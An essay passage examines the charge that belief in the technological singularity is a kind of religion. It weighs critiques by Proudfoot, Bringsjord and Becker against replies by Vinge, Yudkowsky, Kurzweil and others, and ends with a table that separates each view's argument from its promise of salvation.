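Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has almost none of the features Geraci lists. Its premises include no complaint about the body, no heavenly world and no new bodies. It allows that a war or a deliberate effort could prevent the outcome, so it doesn't describe an inevitable plan. I. J. Good is slightly closer to Geraci's description, because he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

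### Proudfoot on software immortals

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticizes the fusion of science and religion she sees in Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom, which she calls "techno-supernaturalism", in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Bostrom promises posthumans a joy that present-day people "cannot fathom". Proudfoot compares this to the twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides' teaching that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come. She objects that a promise only posthumans can understand has very little content.

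One of her best arguments does not depend on the religious comparison. Moravec expects uploaded people to keep improving their software, but if a person is a pattern, changing the pattern seems to replace the person. Treating small changes as harmless can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patterns belong to the same person if they are at least 90 per cent alike, and each upgrade changes a different 6 per cent. The woman after the first upgrade is the original woman, and the woman after the second is the woman after the first, so she should also be the original woman. But she is only 88 per cent like the original, so by the same rule she is someone else.

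Proudfoot considers the idea that identity comes in degrees, but doubts whether it makes sense to call someone's survival half true. In a reply, Francis Heylighen calls this "analytic nitpicking". He says people change almost completely between birth and adulthood but remain themselves because the change is continuous. That is a reasonable defence of replacing a brain gradually, which he thinks could work, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes a machine will re-create them decades after their death.

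Proudfoot argues that Kurzweil and Tipler both rely on faith. Kurzweil admits that a copy would not be him, yet keeps the theory that implies it would. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's view that faith means believing what seems false to our understanding. The comparison is a little harsh, since philosophers often keep a theory despite an unsolved puzzle. She is more convincing about Tipler, because nothing in physics supports his expectation that future superintelligences will resurrect the dead. He bases it partly on the claim that honouring one's parents is a universal moral principle.

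She suggests that the Singularity may appeal to people as a treatment for the fear of death, but adds in a footnote that this does not make the hypothesis false. DeLashmutt's *Immanence for Transcendence* likewise takes its examples of technological faith from Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil. These critics mostly study the same few authors, the ones who promise the most.

### A charge that reaches Good and Chalmers

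Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello go further in another chapter of the collection, challenging the argument of Good and Chalmers itself. They call belief in it fideism, which means believing something with little or no evidence. They accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, so they ask how strong the premises are. Their scale runs from "counterbalanced", where the evidence is equal on both sides, through "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident" to "certain". They count anyone who relies on a premise below "probable" as a fideist.

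They first point out that human minds might process information in a way no ordinary computer can, in which case such computers would never reach human level. This means human-level AI is not certain, but hardly any forecast is, and the important question is whether it is probable. On that question, they argue that more than two thousand years after Aristotle's work on logic, computers still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They admit that "this isn't much of an argument".

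The comparison with religion has become much weaker since 2012. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, and a month later the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The premises about what happens after human-level AI are still unsettled, because nobody has measured precisely enough whether improvements will keep leading to more improvements.

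Their other objection is that no believer explains how a superhuman mind would differ from a human one. Vinge answered in the same book that a machine that passes the Turing test, run much faster, would already amount to weak superhumanity. He also thought that pure rationalism was "not much use outside of mathematics", and that people should compare scenarios and watch for signs of each.

Bringsjord and his co-authors also changed the claim they were testing. They required superintelligence within a century, whereas Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step alone. Even so, they say their conclusion does not imply that the singularity won't happen.

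The comparison fits the economists even less well. Nordhaus tested his own model of explosive growth and concluded that the singularity was not near. Someone who believed in the singularity for religious motives would be unlikely to test the idea.

### Becker and technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, broadened the criticism in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, in which he rejects mind uploading, digital immortality and cities on Mars. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* lists Altman, Musk, Jeff Bezos, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among his targets, and Karpf's *Book Review* adds Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, which include perfect health and immortality, according to Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025).

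Becker sees these ideas as parts of one vision in which technology saves humanity, and many people in Silicon Valley may well see them that way too. But one of the ideas can be wrong without the others being wrong. Even if Mars is too poisonous to settle, as he argues, that would be no reason to doubt that a machine could design a better machine.

Becker also disputes the premises. According to Grossman's (2025) review of the book, *More Everything Forever*, he argues that exponential trends end, resources are limited, new technological paradigms become harder to find, and scientists understand too little about the brain. Becker concludes that human-level AI is at best a long way off. These objections are more useful than the religious comparison because they would matter even if nobody hoped for salvation. Limits on computing would be a serious problem for Kurzweil's dates. But ignorance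 about the brain has not held AI developers back much, and Becker's conclusion already looks doubtful in late 2026.

Becker has since extended his criticism to people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. According to Religion News Service, he argued in *The Atlantic* that they serve the same interests as people who think it will solve every problem. This is a different charge, since a forecast of extinction offers no salvation and lacks the heavenly world and purified bodies in Geraci's definition. Becker may be right that talk of doom helps AI companies by making AI seem more powerful, but that doesn't show the forecast is wrong.

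### How people on the inside reply

In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky used "apocalyptism" to mean the view that the whole subject is "geek religion". He complained that a reader could come away with this idea and none of the three actual theses. The idea can't be tested because it includes no superhuman mind, feedback loop or growth curve.

This is a fair complaint about careless readers, but not about Gray or Geraci, who quote the books they discuss. Yudkowsky had also given such readers some encouragement by arguing in 1998 that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable. Vinge replied that he found this attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He wrote that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. Sandberg had warned in the same discussion against treating the singularity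 as destiny.

Vinge thought the combination could sometimes be correct, so people had to watch what happened. He had already admitted that inner needs may have drawn him to the subject, and he thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was self-deceiving. His admission supports the charge about motive, but it also shows a sensible response, which is to check one's favourite conclusions more carefully.

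Kurzweil accepts much of the religious language, so critics who call his view religious are agreeing with him. He says, in passages that Cannon collects, that "we need a new religion", which would keep traditional faiths' respect for human consciousness and add the importance of knowledge. He thinks a main role of religion has been to rationalise death, because until recently people could do little else about it.

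Kurzweil argues differently when he defends his forecasts. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had accused him of choosing data to fit his curves and of ignoring how poor software was. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2001. That is 10,000 times as many words per dollar. Anyone can check this example without sharing his hopes, though vocabulary is a crude measure of quality and one product doesn't establish a trend. He left a role for "philosophy, which we sometimes call religion" in questions about consciousness, which he thinks no measurement can settle.

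Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, accepts the comparison and sees no insult in it. He thinks religion is evolving, not dying, and cites as evidence that Kurzweil became widely known as a thinker only after he began to use religious language. Vice's *How Would the World's Religions Respond to the Singularity* reports that some Mormons and Christians have founded associations that consider transhumanism compatible with their faith.

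Other believers reject the comparison. Meridian Magazine's *Can We Become Immortal and Superintelligent by Uploading Our Brains to Supercomputers*, written for Latter-day Saints, objects that immortality through Christ involves a moral transformation, whereas technological immortality only has to be bought. This difference is real, because God defeats evil in the apocalypses Geraci studied, but an upload could be as selfish as the person it came from.

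### Removing the promise of salvation

One way to judge the comparison is to remove every promise of salvation from an interpretation of the singularity and see whether an argument remains.

| Reading | Promise removed | Argument that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | Immortality, if people could tailor the event | Technology will probably create superhuman minds, whose progress would be harder to understand |
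| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Good's hope that the machine would save the species | Machines that are better at design can create still better machines |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Life without a fixed end, and the return of the dead | Each advance supplies tools for the next, so progress speeds up |
| Merger and a waking universe (Kurzweil) | Freedom from the body's limits, and a cosmic destiny | People may add machines to their brains to keep up, and intelligence may reorganise matter |
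| Economic singularity (Nordhaus and others) | None | Machines replace scarce workers, so growth can feed on itself |

Part of every position in the table survives, but not always the part its author cared about most. Good's and Chalmers's arguments keep all their premises, as do the economists'. Kurzweil keeps his growth curves and a forecast about brain implants, but loses much of what he promised in his subtitle. The comparison with religion accurately describes a large part of his text, and of Moravec's and Tipler's.

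In the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden and colleagues similarly distinguish a singularity of artificial minds, for which they cite Good and Vinge, from one in which posthumans overcome ageing, disease and death, for which they cite Kurzweil. The criticism that the second resembles a religion does not automatically apply to the first.

An argument can pass the test and still be bad. Von Foerster's population equation involved no promise of salvation, but it still failed. Conversely, Heylighen describes Tipler as a devout Catholic who takes doctrine rather literally, which may explain why Tipler wanted to prove that the dead will rise. But it takes physics to find the weak points in his proof, which are its assumptions about black holes and dark energy.

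The comparison is most harmful when it replaces the question of whether the claims are true. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) says that to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is true or accurate is "to mistake the nature of prophecy", and treats the idea as something like a science-fiction novel, valuable for what it reveals about its author. That is a good way to read his passages about a universe filled with spirit, but a poor way to read his forecast that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, which could prove wrong and which he has bet on.
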